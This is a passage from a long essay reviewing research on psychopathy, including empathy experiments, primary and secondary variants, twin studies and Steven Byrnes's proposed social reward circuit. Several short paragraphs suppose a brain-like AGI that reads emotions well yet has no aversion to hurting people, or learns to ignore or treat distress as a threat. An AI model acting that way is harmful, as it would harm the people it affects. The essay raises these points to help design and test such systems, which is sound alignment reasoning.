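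The prefrontal evidence is no stronger. *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 brain-scanning studies of adults. The studies contained 1,573 tests of whether psychopathy was related to the structure or activity of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and two neighbouring regions. Of these tests, 85.4 per cent found no significant relation.

A high rate of null results does not by itself refute Blair's model, because small studies usually miss weak effects. Also, 14.6 per cent of the results were significant, more than the 5 per cent or so expected by chance, though selective publication could explain some of the excess. But if small samples were the main problem, larger studies should have found effects much more often, and they found them only marginally more often. The significant results were also widely scattered, which would be surprising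 if one faulty region caused them all.

Deming and colleagues add that recent systematic reviews have found that the amygdala is less consistently related to psychopathy than researchers had thought. Hardly anyone has tried to exactly repeat a brain-scanning study of psychopathy, so it is hard to know which of the conflicting results to trust.

Even a reliable difference in the prefrontal cortex would be ambiguous, because that region might be healthy but receive too little information from the amygdala. Blair wrote that only a task that does not involve the amygdala could settle this. His earlier work suggests go/no-go and stop-signal tasks, which require no learning from reward or punishment. Gillespie and colleagues found a weak link between psychopathic traits and performance on these tasks, which suggests that any separate prefrontal problem is small, at least for holding back a response.

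The IES claims that people with psychopathy learn poorly from punishment, and that the fault lies in the amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The first claim could be right even if the second is wrong. The evidence for weak learning from punishment is fairly good, especially since the large 2025 study, but the evidence for a fault in those brain regions has weakened as more has come in.

### From a victim's distress to a dislike of harm

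The essential component of the IES model is the learning that turns other people's distress into a lasting dislike of the acts that cause it. A person must find the distress unpleasant and associate that unpleasantness with the act. *Moral Thinking and Empathy in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Children and Adolescents* summarises a later version of Blair's theory in which a fault in either can prevent people from feeling that harmful acts are bad.

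The two faults would produce different people. A man who minded other people's distress but could not learn from it would feel awful each time he made his wife cry, then do the same thing the next day. He would hardly be callous. If he instead learned well but did not mind distress, he would quickly learn to avoid fines and prison, but never learn anything from his wife's tears. This second man's lack of feeling is much closer to that of Cleckley's charming patients, though most of them managed their lives far less well.

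Later versions of the theory therefore list two impairments: a weak response to other people's distress (involving the amygdala) and poor learning and decision-making (involving the prefrontal cortex and striatum). This fits the evidence better, but it gives up the single-fault explanation that made the IES model attractive. Pressing too often for losing numbers in the number game would now be a sign of the second impairment, which explains recklessness, and would reveal little about why someone is callous.

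The treatment Blair suggested in 2007 also has two parts. A drug might make the amygdala more responsive, and therapy could then teach the patient to associate hurting people with an emotional response to their distress. He thought the drug would probably be necessary but not enough, because the patient would still have to learn to associate the stronger emotional response with the right acts. He offered this only as a hypothesis, when most clinicians regarded psychopathy as untreatable.

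In a brain-like AGI, a general weakness in learning from penalties would be easy to notice, because the system would keep making serious mistakes in whatever it did. Programmers would find it harder to spot a system that learned well from every penalty it received but received none when it upset someone. It could do excellent work and avoid everything its programmers had thought to penalise, without acquiring a dislike of hurting people.

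## Experiments in which psychopathic offenders empathise when asked to

All of Blair's theories assume that other people's distress has little effect on someone with psychopathy. Three experiments suggest that the effect may depend on what the person has been asked to do. In each, people with psychopathic traits reacted unusually when given no direction, but almost normally when the task directed them to consider another person's feelings or point of view. Several theories can explain these results, but they give different reasons why the instructions help.

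### Films of hands

Medical Xpress' *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* (2013) describes an experiment in which Harma Meffert and colleagues had 18 offenders with psychopathy brought from secure institutions to a brain scanner in the Dutch city of Groningen. The researchers first asked the offenders and a comparison group to watch short films, as they would a favourite film, of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. They then showed the films again and asked the participants to try to feel what one of the people in the film was feeling. Finally, the researchers touched the participants' own hands in similar ways, including slapping them, to find out which parts of each person's brain responded.

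Seeing someone get hurt activates some of the same brain regions as being hurt. This shared activation was weaker in the psychopathic offenders than in the comparison group during the first showing, but the difference almost entirely disappeared during the second. The researchers concluded that psychopathic people can empathise but are less inclined to. Christian Keysers, the senior researcher, compared their empathy to a switch that is off by default.

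The evidence that the response was normal with the instruction is weaker than the evidence that it was reduced without it. Two groups of 18 would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it were large (d of about 0.95), so a moderate difference could have remained undetected after the instruction. Participants also always received the instruction with the second showing of the films. Psychopathic prisoners had startled normally at unpleasant pictures they had already seen, so familiarity with the films might have helped as much as the instruction did.

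### Dots on a wall

In 2018, Lindsey Drayton and colleagues at Yale gave 106 prisoners a test that involves no pain or emotion. Each man saw a picture of a room with a human figure, or avatar, dressed as a prison inmate. If the avatar is facing a wall with two dots on it and a third dot is on the wall behind it, the prisoner can see three dots, but only two are visible from the avatar's position. On some trials the prisoner had to report his own count, and on others the avatar's.

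People are usually slower and make more mistakes when the two counts differ than when they are the same. Psychologists call this interference, and it can occur in both directions:

| Question | Correct answer | Number that gets in the way | Name of the effect | Psychopathic prisoners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many dots does the avatar see? | 2 | 3, his own count | Egocentric interference | About as much as other prisoners |
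| How many dots do you see? | 3 | 2, the avatar's count | Altercentric interference | No sign of it |

Altercentric interference is the more surprising of the two effects, because a man who only has to count the dots he sees could ignore the avatar, yet most people seem to work out its view anyway. The psychopathic prisoners apparently did not, though they could still take the avatar's point of view when the question required it. The less altercentric interference a man showed, the more assault charges he tended to have.

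Arielle Baskin-Sommers, one of the researchers, had worked with Newman on the startle experiments. According to Medical Xpress (2018), she thinks psychopathic people consider what others are thinking only when a goal requires it. This would explain why a psychopathic swindler can study his victims closely, while another psychopathic man, or the same one on another day, starts a fight without considering how the other person will react.

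Psychologists dispute whether the dot task measures thinking about other minds. The avatar faces one wall, so it might just draw attention there, as an arrow would. *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?* describes an experiment that replaced the avatar with an arrow or a two-coloured block. Both caused some interference, but the human figure caused the most, and interference was related to how empathetic people said they were only when the figure was human. Other studies suggest that the task does not measure thinking about other minds, and *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task* casts doubt on whether even ordinary people take the avatar's view automatically.

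If the avatar merely directs attention, as an arrow would, Drayton's result is weak evidence about empathy. The psychopathic men would just have been good at ignoring something irrelevant, as they were when a misleading word was printed apart from the colour they had to name.

### The eyes of a frightened face

The third experiment, which Mark Dadds and colleagues published in 2006, tested boys from the general population on naming facial expressions. *Emotion Processing in Children with Conduct Problems and Callous-Unemotional Traits* gives the correlations between callous-unemotional traits and accuracy in recognising fear:

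| Instruction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| None | −.36 |
| Look at the eyes | .05 |
| Look at the mouth | −.24 |

If half of all boys were poor at recognising fear, a correlation of −.36 would mean that about 68 in 100 callous boys were poor at it, compared with 32 in 100 others. When the boys looked at the eyes, this difference disappeared. The eyes matter because frightened people open them wide, showing more of the whites. In a later study, Dadds and colleagues found that callous children looked at the eyes of fearful faces less often and for less time. *Psychopathic traits are associated with reduced attention to the eyes* reports a similar tendency in men who were not offenders.

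That paper also describes SM, a patient with a damaged amygdala. SM did not look at the eyes of fearful faces and recognised fear poorly, but did as well as other people when told to look at the eyes. The amygdala may therefore help to direct gaze towards signs of fear. If so, poor attention to the eyes could result from the weak amygdala in Blair's theories, and the Dadds experiment would not favour Newman over Blair. Correctly naming the fear in a face also does not show that a boy cares about it.

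### Where the theories part

The table lists the predictions of three theories for these experiments. According to the motivational account, psychopathic people can attend to others' feelings and share them, but rarely have a reason to.

| Theory | Films of hands | Dots | Frightened faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention theory | Normal response once attention is on the feelings | Little interference from the avatar or from an arrow | Better recognition once the boy looks at the eyes |
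| VIM | Weak response to pain, even with instructions | Normal interference, because nobody is in distress | Better recognition with instructions, but fear still doesn't bother the boy |
| Motivational account | Normal response given any good reason to empathise | Little interference from the avatar, normal interference from an arrow | Better recognition given any good reason to look |

The dot task is the hardest of the three for the VIM to explain. Two dots on a wall are not a distress cue, so someone who lacks only an aversion to distress should take the avatar's view as automatically as anyone else. The films are also hard to explain, because an instruction cannot supply a missing mechanism. Blair could reply that the offenders compensated for the missing mechanism by imagining their own hands being slapped.

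Newman's attention theory fits the experiment with the dots well, but it fits the other two less well than it first appears to. The theory concerns information outside a person's current goal. The boys' goal was to identify the expression, and the eyes were the best place to look. The offenders watching the films had no other task to distract them. Newman's supporters could say that the details of a new film are enough to occupy attention, as they said about new pictures in the startle experiments, but then almost any weak response to something new would support the theory.

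The motivational account can explain all three results, partly because it predicts so little. An instruction gives people a reason to make an effort, but it also tells them what to attend to. An improvement after an instruction therefore cannot show whether they had lacked motivation or had been attending to something else.

### Ability, tendency and habit

In *Dissociating the ability and propensity for empathy*, Keysers and Gazzola draw on the film experiment to make a general distinction between the ability to empathise, which is what people can do when they try, and the propensity to empathise, which is what they do when nobody asks. They suggest that the propensity may better predict whether someone will make sacrifices to help others. This is plausible, since usually nobody asks a passer-by to imagine how a stranger in trouble feels.

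Psychopathic offenders may have a weak tendency to empathise because the habit never formed, as empathising brought them no reward. Scientific American's *Empathy as a choice part 2* describes a similar theory about autism, in which children who find social contact less rewarding get less practice at reading other people. The same could happen in psychopathy for a different reason. A girl who loves making her friend laugh and hates seeing her cry has good reason to keep guessing what her friend feels, and after thousands of guesses she does it without trying. A boy who gets nothing from his friend's laughter or tears has no reason to practise, though he can still work out what his friend feels if someone asks him.

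On this reading, the parts of the brain used for empathy may be intact in psychopathic people, and their lack of attention to others would result from a drive that is set unusually low. One difficulty is that if a boy's ability to share feelings were entirely normal, sharing his friend's pleasure should feel good, and he would have a reason to do it again. So either he doesn't feel much when he empathises, which means he lacks more than a habit, or empathising has drawbacks for him that outweigh the benefits.

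Drayton and colleagues have suggested something close to the second possibility. As *Thinking about Others' Minds* explains, failing to take other people's perspectives may let psychopathic people avoid the emotional consequences of what they do to others. They would then have something unpleasant to avoid, whereas the habit theory supposes that other people's feelings hardly affect them. The two accounts call for different essential components. The habit theory calls for a reward or punishment that depends on other people's feelings. If psychopathic people are avoiding distress that they would otherwise feel, they already have that component and lack something that keeps them from ignoring other people's perspectives.

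A brain-like AGI could have the same gap between ability and tendency. It might predict people's feelings accurately when a task required it, and otherwise not consider them. Training it to read emotions better would not close the gap, because it would already read them well.

### Is the response real, and is it concern?

The psychologist Essi Viding called Meffert's finding extremely interesting, but she cautions in the BBC's *Psychopathic criminals have empathy switch* that although the offenders could produce a typical brain response with effort, this "doesn't mean they have the same empathetic experience". *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* likewise calls the researchers' interpretation somewhat speculative, because the only evidence is brain activity. Actors can work themselves into a character's grief and feel fine after the performance, so even if the offenders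 really felt something, it might not have been concern for the person in the film.

Later studies have found similar brain responses. Shane and Groat scanned 67 people on probation or parole, 15 of whom scored 30 or more on the PCL-R. Participants saw upsetting pictures, such as burn victims and people crying, and were told to watch naturally, increase their emotional response or decrease it. The high scorers responded less than the other groups in the left insula and parts of the prefrontal cortex when they watched naturally, but in no region when they tried to increase their emotion. The researchers used a different set of pictures for each instruction, so familiarity with the pictures cannot explain this result, though it might explain Meffert's.

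Two details make this result harder to interpret. The groups did not differ significantly in how strongly they said they felt, even when they simply watched, a condition in which their brain responses did differ. Across all participants, trying to decrease emotion also raised activity in several regions, including the insula, so some of the increase must come from effort. It cannot all come from effort, because trying to increase emotion raised activity in the left insula and amygdala more than trying to decrease it did.

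*Reduced Multivoxel Pattern Similarity of Vicarious Neural Pain Responses in Psychopathy* came closer to repeating Meffert's experiment. Twenty-one people from the general public felt painful pressure and watched a live video of a stranger feeling it too. In those with stronger psychopathic traits, the pattern of activity in the left anterior insula was less similar between the two situations. This relation did not appear after participants were asked to empathise, but with so few people, that is weak evidence that it had gone.

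A larger study had a different result. Jean Decety and colleagues showed 121 prisoners pictures of bodily injuries and asked them to imagine the injury happening either to themselves or to someone else. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* reports that the regions involved in empathy for pain responded in highly psychopathic men when they imagined themselves in pain, but not when they imagined another person in pain. Activity in the ventral striatum, which responds to expected rewards, rose instead. That rise is not enough to conclude that the men enjoyed the idea. But they did not respond normally even when the researchers asked them to think about another person's pain, which is a serious problem for the view that they lack only attention. The result also supports the suspicion that Meffert's offenders succeeded by imagining their own hands being hurt.

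The ability to understand other people may also be slightly impaired. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, a 2023 meta-analysis, combined 142 results from 7,463 people and found a correlation of −.126 between psychopathic traits and scores on tests of what others think and feel. If half of all people did badly on such tests, about 56 in 100 high scorers on psychopathy would do badly, compared with 44 in 100 low scorers. The analysis left out tests scored only on speed, so it measures the ability to understand others rather than the tendency to do so, though low scores may partly reflect a lack of effort by people who have little interest in other minds.

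The impairment is less certain in offenders. In studies of people in prisons and psychiatric institutions, the correlation was −.107, with a plausible range from −.237 to .023. The typical study in the meta-analysis had about a 22 per cent chance of detecting the average effect, and a study would need about 388 people to raise that chance to 80 per cent. A small experiment that finds "intact" understanding in psychopathic offenders therefore rules out only a large impairment.

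Some callous people may even be better than others at judging social situations. In *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors*, Gillespie and Abu-Akel tested 92 adults with a film about social interactions. Meaner participants were less likely to read too much into what the characters were thinking. This fits the idea that they are less inclined to think about other minds, which would help when there is little to infer.

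### Telling missing attention from missing motivation

An experiment could separate the two by directing attention without asking for empathy. Psychopathic and other prisoners could watch a live video of a stranger's hand under painful pressure. In the first condition they would only watch. In the second they would also press a key whenever the fingers tensed, so they would have to attend to the signs of pain. In the third they would press the key and also earn money for guessing accurately how much it hurt. An eye tracker could check that they looked at the hand equally closely in the second and third conditions.

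If only attention is missing, pressing the key should produce a normal response, and the money should add little. If motivation is missing, the men should respond weakly while pressing the key and normally once they have a reason to care about the answer. If they lack an aversion to distress, they might guess the pain accurately and earn the money but not show the usual bodily response in any condition.

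The researchers should then let the men give up some of their earnings to spare the stranger another round, because only such a choice would show concern. In a related design, Mayer (2018) had violent offenders watch videos meant to arouse empathy and then play a dictator game, in which one person decides how to share money with another. According to *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of moral dilemmas, it is still an open question whether deliberately thinking about other people's emotions changes what psychopathic people decide.

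A cheaper experiment would repeat the dot task with an arrow in place of the avatar. If psychopathic prisoners ignored the arrow as completely as they ignored the avatar, they would be good at ignoring distractions in general. If the arrow slowed them as much as it slows other people, but the avatar did not, their indifference would be specific to people.

Neither experiment would show which problem came first, because a child who gains nothing from other people's feelings could grow into an adult who no longer notices them. *Patterns of Contagious Yawning and Itching Differ Amongst Adults With Autistic Traits* cites a report that callous children made less eye contact with their caregivers as infants, but an infant might look away because faces don't catch his attention or because he doesn't enjoy them. Training might distinguish these explanations better. A therapist could teach callous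 children to look at people's eyes until they did it without thinking. If attention was the original problem, the children would begin to feel what other children feel, which should keep the habit going. If other people's feelings still meant nothing to them, the habit should fade after the training ended.

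## Two groups with the same callous behaviour: primary and secondary psychopathy

In the 1940s Benjamin Karpman, a psychiatrist at a large public hospital in Washington, argued that his psychopathic patients were callous for different reasons, whereas most of the theorists discussed so far looked for one thing that all callous people lack. Some of his patients seemed to have been born callous. In others he could identify a cause, usually how their parents had treated them. Psychologists now call these two kinds primary and secondary psychopathy.

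Kimonis (2023), in *The Emotionally Sensitive Child-Adverse Parenting Experiences-Allostatic (Over)Load (ESCAPE-AL) Model*, describes one of Karpman's secondary cases, Sylvia Budd. She was playing truant at six. She stole, set fires, attacked other children and animals, and showed no remorse. Her mother had tried several times to end the pregnancy, and when Sylvia was five weeks old sent her to a day nursery, where the staff neglected her. Karpman suspected that guilt, frustration and unreturned love caused her rages, and that she committed crimes to escape feelings she could not bear. According to *Psychopathy Subtypes in Offenders*, he thought that only primary psychopaths were incapable of love and guilt.

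He classed Sylvia as secondary because he had found a cause in her childhood, so a patient whose childhood he knew little about would tend to look primary. He also guessed at Sylvia's inner conflicts and described no particular symptoms of anxiety.

### Sorting prisoners who pass the same cut-off

Later researchers used cluster analysis, a statistical method that puts people with similar scores together without anyone deciding beforehand what the groups should be. Hicks, Markon and colleagues (2004), in *Identifying Psychopathy Subtypes on the Basis of Personality Structure*, applied it to the personality scores of 96 male prisoners who counted as psychopathic on the PCL-R. Two groups fitted the scores best. The "emotionally stable" men were confident and rarely felt stressed. The "aggressive" men were often angry or upset, had little self-restraint and cared little about being close to people.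 (These are the calm and aggressive prisoners whose boldness Lilienfeld and colleagues later compared.)

The PCL-R therefore gives the same label to men with quite different personalities. This fits Karpman's idea, but personality scores alone cannot show how the men became that way.

In 2007 Jennifer Skeem and colleagues studied 367 people imprisoned for violent crimes and grouped the 123 who counted as psychopathic by anxiety as well as PCL-R scores. They again found two groups. The anxious group had somewhat fewer psychopathic traits but about as much antisocial behaviour. Its members were more irritable and had more symptoms of mental illness, including features of borderline personality disorder, a condition marked by unstable moods and relationships. *Personality Constellations in Incarcerated Men Who Scored High on Psychopathy* (Blagov, 2009) used a different method with 91 men and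 found similar types. Secondary psychopaths also tend to report more childhood trauma, according to *A Latent Profile Analysis of Violent Offenders Based on PCL-R Factor Scores*.

The two groups may respond differently to treatment. *Relations of Distinct Psychopathic Personality Traits with Anxiety and Fear* (Gillespie, Mitchell and colleagues, 2015) cites evidence that secondary offenders are more likely than primary offenders to change during treatment, but reoffend about as often. There was a similar pattern in children when Fleming, Neo and colleagues (2023) tested a form of parent training in *Treatment Outcomes of Children with Primary Versus Secondary Callous-Unemotional Traits*. *The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits* (Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues, 2026) reports that both groups benefited, but the anxious children improved faster and then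 lost their gains faster. Perhaps the anxious children's behaviour depends more on current conditions at home.

Skeem, Monahan and Mulvey (2002), in *Psychopathy, Treatment Involvement, and Subsequent Violence Among Civil Psychiatric Patients*, studied 871 patients, 72 of whom they classed as psychopathic. With enough treatment, the psychopathic patients seemed as likely as the others to become less violent. This is evidence against the belief, which many clinicians came to hold, that everyone with a high score is "virtually incurable", as Karpman said of the typical psychopath. But the researchers did not separate the variants, so the improvement might have occurred mainly in one of them.

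### Callous children with and without anxiety

Much of the newer evidence comes from children and teenagers. Researchers usually call callous-unemotional traits primary when anxiety is low and secondary when it is high. According to Kimonis, 13 to 41 per cent of antisocial young people have the primary variant and 4 to 30 per cent have the secondary.

People with the secondary variant often had a bad childhood. *Functional Connectivity of the Nucleus Accumbens across Variants of Callous-Unemotional Traits* cites a review in which 83.3 per cent of studies found more abuse, trauma or other adversity in the secondary variant. Kimonis cites a meta-analysis of 29 studies with 9,894 people, in which maltreatment correlated .23 with callous-unemotional traits, and more strongly where anxiety was high. But maltreatment alone does not identify the variant. The forensic patient whose father and brothers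 hit him with a broom grew up to be proud, manipulative and remorseless, much like the textbook primary psychopath.

Gao, Guariguata and Kofler (2025), in *Variants of Callous–Unemotional Traits in Middle Childhood*, studied 340 children aged eight to ten in Brooklyn. They divided the third with the highest callous-unemotional scores into an anxious group and a calm group. The anxious callous children were more aggressive and delinquent than the calm ones and had suffered more verbal abuse. The calm callous children had also suffered more verbal abuse than children who were neither callous nor anxious, so their callousness need not be purely inborn.

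Anger may separate the groups better than the amount of violence does. Gao and colleagues describe a study of imprisoned boys in which 82 per cent of the anxious callous boys' violent incidents were angry responses to provocation, compared with 54 per cent for the calm callous boys. In Brooklyn, however, the two callous groups reported similar levels of angry aggression.

The most important difference for theories of callousness is how the two groups react to distress. In one test, two pictures appear briefly and a dot then replaces one of them. People respond faster to the dot if they were attending to the picture it replaces. On this test, imprisoned boys with secondary traits turned their attention towards pictures of distress more than boys with primary traits did. In another study, boys with secondary traits startled more strongly at unpleasant pictures than antisocial boys with few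 psychopathic traits did (d of about 0.6). Similarly, Meffert and colleagues found that the right amygdala responded more strongly to fearful faces in callous youths who had suffered a lot of maltreatment than in callous youths who had suffered little.

Kimonis took part in the first two of these studies, so it would help if an independent laboratory repeated them. Gao and colleagues describe another study that similarly found that anxious callous children startled more strongly than calm callous children at violent, fearful and angry material. As far as these tests can show, anxious callous boys have the reaction to distress that Blair thought callous people lacked.

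### Two brain studies that disagree

Sethi, McCrory and colleagues (2018), in *Primary and Secondary Variants of Psychopathy in a Volunteer Sample*, looked for the same contrast in adults. From 1,444 volunteers, they chose 150 with strong psychopathic traits (50 with low anxiety and 100 with high anxiety) and 82 for comparison. They scanned all 232 while the participants looked at emotional faces.

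Fearful faces produced less activity in the amygdala and insula of the primary group than in the comparison group, while the secondary group did not differ from the comparison group in either region. The secondary group instead had weaker responses in several other areas. Both groups responded less in the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps to regulate emotion. If Blair's theory of a weak amygdala is right, it seems to apply only to the primary group.

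*Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning* provides contrary evidence. The researchers began with 66 male prisoners and dropped 16, mostly because of movement or technical faults. PsyPost reports that the primary psychopaths reacted to a signal of danger much as the comparison group did, while the secondary psychopaths had reduced activity in the amygdala and anterior cingulate. Schultz, one of the researchers, suggested that the low fear found in earlier studies "may be specific to secondary psychopaths".

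Both results could be correct, because one experiment tested responses to other people's fearful faces and the other tested how prisoners learned about a danger to themselves. Primary psychopaths might therefore fear for themselves normally but be little affected by other people's fear, which would favour Blair's VIM over the low-fear theory. But this does not fit Lykken's maze, where calm psychopathic prisoners were the ones who failed to avoid shocks. The groups in the prison study were also small once the researchers had divided the prisoners by anxiety.

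### Is the calm kind inherited?

If callousness is partly inherited, identical twins, who share all their genes, should resemble each other more than fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. Tomlinson and colleagues tested this in 1,196 American children from poorer neighbourhoods and 13,486 British seven-year-olds. In Britain, callous-unemotional scores correlated .65 between identical twins and .37 between fraternal twins. Doubling the difference between these correlations gives a rough estimate that genes account for 56 per cent of the variation in scores, and the full model gave 59 per cent.

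They then asked whether these influences change with a child's anxiety. Suppose m is anxiety on a scale from 0, for no symptoms, to 1, for the highest score in the sample. In one version of their model for the British twins, the variation in callousness has two parts:

genetic part = (0.87 − 0.22m)²

nonshared part = (0.34 + 0.87m)²

The nonshared part covers whatever makes twins in the same family differ for reasons other than genes, including errors in the questionnaire. These formulas give the following values:

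| Anxiety (m) | Genetic part | Nonshared part | Genetic share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 87% |
| 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 49% |

The genetic share falls mainly because the nonshared environmental part grows, as it did in both countries. It is much less certain that the genetic part itself falls, because the fall was not significant in the American sample, and in another version of the British model the genetic part rose with anxiety.

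This is some of the best evidence that callousness has different origins in anxious and calm children, but it does not show that maltreatment makes the difference. Neither sample had a measure of trauma. A violent parent often frightens both twins, which should make them more alike, but such shared experiences had almost no influence in either sample. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest that one twin may have worse experiences than the other. Parents may also rate anxious children less consistently, since answers to the seven questions used in Britain were not very consistent with one another.

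An earlier study of the same British twins, by Humayun and colleagues in 2014, also makes it hard to treat anxious callousness as simply acquired. Among the most callous tenth, they estimated genetic influence at 75 per cent for the calm children and 66 per cent for the anxious ones. The difference was well within chance, though with only 119 anxious children the study could have missed a real one. Even if abuse causes secondary callousness, genes may affect which abused children become callous.

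### How a strong response could end in callousness

The earlier theories of weak emotion can explain primary psychopathy fairly directly, because they assume that other people's distress had little effect on the person from the start. Secondary psychopathy is harder to explain, because the person once reacted strongly to other people's distress, and perhaps still does, yet acts as though it did not matter.

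One proposal is that the person has suppressed the feeling. In 1996 Stephen Porter compared secondary psychopathy with post-traumatic stress disorder and argued that repeated abuse can "turn off" a child's developing conscience. A girl who is terrified every evening may learn to feel as little as possible, and lose her sympathy for others along with her fear. Porter expected such people to dissociate, or detach from their own feelings and experiences. Kimonis reports that most studies have not found more dissociation in the secondary variant. However, imprisoned youths with secondary traits reported feeling more numb to fear and sadness, and less clear about their own emotions, than those with primary traits.

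Kimonis proposes that the callousness comes from damage rather than from a learned defence. On this account, the child is unusually sensitive from birth, and the parent who should provide comfort is the main source of fear. Years of stress then wear out the body's stress system. In a study of 232 imprisoned teenagers, those with secondary traits had the highest ratio of cortisol, a stress hormone, to DHEA, which protects against some of cortisol's effects. Results for cortisol alone are mixed, and a hormone ratio measured in prison cannot show whether the stress came before the callousness.

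Neither numbing nor damage easily explains why these young people still startle so strongly and attend so quickly to distress. Anger could explain this better. If crying at home usually meant that a beating was about to start, a boy might come to hear crying as a warning. Another child's tears would then upset him greatly, but he would defend himself or lash out. This explanation would fit the hostile prisoners in the clustering studies, but nobody has shown that they became callous this way. Byrnes also separates a low-arousal type of psychopathy from an angry one.

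The explanations predict different outcomes over time. An angry person should feel some remorse after calming down. A numb person might begin to feel more after living somewhere safe for a while, but a person with a damaged stress system might not recover even then. Researchers could follow callous children who move from abusive homes to good foster families and repeatedly test their reactions to distress. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* points out that childhood callous-unemotional traits can change and need not lead to adult psychopathy, so such a study could find improvement.

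### Two kinds of people or two kinds of trait?

Many researchers use "primary" and "secondary" more loosely, as names for Factor 1 and Factor 2 of the PCL-R. *Effects of Primary and Secondary Psychopathy on Deontological and Utilitarian Response Tendencies*, from 2022, derives the two kinds of psychopathy from the two-factor model. The Levenson scale, a widely used questionnaire, has a "primary" and a "secondary" subscale.

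This habit has some basis, since Gillespie and colleagues found in both students and violent offenders that people with stronger egocentric traits were less anxious, while those with stronger antisocial traits were more anxious. But a factor is a set of traits that everyone has to some degree, while a variant is a group of people, so two men could both score 14 on Factor 1 and 16 on Factor 2 even if one is calm and the other is anxious and was beaten as a child. *A Latent Profile Analysis of Violent Offenders Based on PCL-R Factor Scores* calls treating the factors as variants "simplistic" and mentions a study of extremely psychopathic offenders in which the primary group also scored very high on antisocial behaviour. When researchers use Factor 2 scores to measure "secondary psychopathy" and report that it goes with poor self-control, the finding may be circular, because Factor 2 already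 includes impulsivity.

Even the stricter groups depend on which measures the researcher enters. The same analysis found four groups among 215 violent offenders in Berlin, based on their PCL-R scores. *Latent profile analysis of psychopathic traits* found five among 1,126 prisoners who filled in a questionnaire. *Psychopathy Subtypes in Offenders* found four groups across the whole sample and three among the men who scored 27 or more. Without a measure of anxiety, the analysis can reveal an anxious group only indirectly. And if researchers define the secondary group by maltreatment, as some have, they cannot count its history of maltreatment as a finding.

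Primary and secondary psychopathy may not be two distinct groups. Gao and colleagues divided callous children at the middle anxiety score, which would have produced two groups even if anxiety varied smoothly. Tomlinson and colleagues treated anxiety as a continuous scale and say there is no agreed level at which a case becomes secondary. If the causes shift gradually as anxiety rises, "primary" and "secondary" are useful names for the two ends of the scale, but many people will fall in between.

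The evidence on trauma has a different problem, which is that much of it relies on what people remember. An anxious prisoner may dwell on a bad childhood more than a calm one would, and a manipulative prisoner may invent abuse to win sympathy. In the Brooklyn study, caregivers reported their own abuse of the child, and some probably hid it. *Out of Sync*, published in 2026, recommends observing parents and young children together. Kimonis cites one study that began early enough to avoid relying on memory. Children who had secondary traits at age three had received less sensitive care from their mothers between the ages of six months and two years than children without conduct problems. But the children may have affected their mothers' care, since they had been more difficult babies, and a baby who cries for hours can exhaust an otherwise patient parent.

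### What a mixed group does to an average

If the two variants really do react differently to distress, an experiment that combines them can give almost any result. Suppose that primary psychopaths score 0.8 standard deviations below other prisoners on some measure of this reaction, and secondary psychopaths score 0.5 above. These figures are invented, but the second is close to the startle result in boys. The average for "psychopaths" then depends on who happens to be in the sample:

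| Share of the group that is primary | Average difference from other prisoners |
|---|---|
| 100% | −0.80 |
| 75% | −0.48 |
| 50% | −0.15 |
| 25% | +0.18 |

If half the participants had a large deficit, the researchers would probably still report none. In the Brooklyn study, 13 per cent of the children had primary traits and 18 per cent had secondary traits. With that mixture, the average would be almost exactly zero.

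Averages can also make a deficit seem more general than it is. If secondary psychopaths reacted normally, an evenly mixed group would score 0.4 below other prisoners, and a theorist might conclude that psychopathic people in general react somewhat weakly. Similarly, if poor self-control or angry violence is concentrated among anxious offenders, it will appear in the group average and look like part of what makes the calm offenders callous.

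Studies of fear and the amygdala may have disagreed so often partly because their groups mixed the two variants. But this explanation could fit almost any conflicting results unless theorists predict beforehand which variant should show the deficit. The two scanning studies both separated people by anxiety, yet one found weak amygdala responses in the high-anxiety group and the other found them in the low-anxiety group.

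A supporter of the VIM or the low-fear theory could reasonably limit it to primary psychopathy. There could still be an essential component whose loss is enough to make someone callous. But if researchers have described secondary psychopathy correctly, having that component is not enough to prevent callousness. The anxious boys in prison noticed distress quickly and reacted strongly to threats, yet they were as callous as the calm ones.

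The same could be true of a brain-like AGI. Its programmers might include a drive that made other people's distress unpleasant, and confirm in tests that the drive worked. But if people's distress often came just before something bad happened to the system, it could learn to treat upset people as a threat. If their distress was very unpleasant and the system could do nothing to help, it could learn to stop thinking about what people feel. The programmers would need to check both whether the drive still produced a signal and what the system had learned from it.

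## Steven Byrnes's proposed social reward circuit, with each deficit put into it

Theories of psychopathy describe a motive that is weak or missing, but a programmer who wanted to build that motive would also need to know how it works. Steven Byrnes has worked on this problem since 2019. He thinks the brain stores learned concepts without labels, as a brain-like AGI would, so no gene can specify in advance which pattern of brain activity will come to mean "my friend is in pain". Yet most people find that thought unpleasant, so some fixed, innate circuit must respond to it.

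In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposed a circuit that would make other people's feelings rewarding or punishing. It has four parts: a signal that one is thinking of a person, a brief reading of how that person seems to feel, a setting for friend or enemy, and a momentary jump in arousal. Each theory of psychopathy places the fault in one of these parts or outside them, so the circuit offers a way to compare the theories.

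### From a face to a feeling

People react to faces, voices and the way humans walk without having to learn what these are. Byrnes attributes this to simple detectors in the brainstem, which respond to patterns of shape, sound and movement and sometimes make mistakes. When a detector fires, it switches on the person signal.

People also care about friends they can't see. Byrnes explains this by comparing it to fear of spiders. A detector makes someone jump when a spider runs across the floor, and a learning process, probably in the amygdala or nearby regions, links the reaction to whatever the person was thinking at that moment. After that, the thought alone can set off the reaction, so the person feels nervous when told there is a spider behind the sofa. In the same way, the thought of an absent friend can switch on the person signal.

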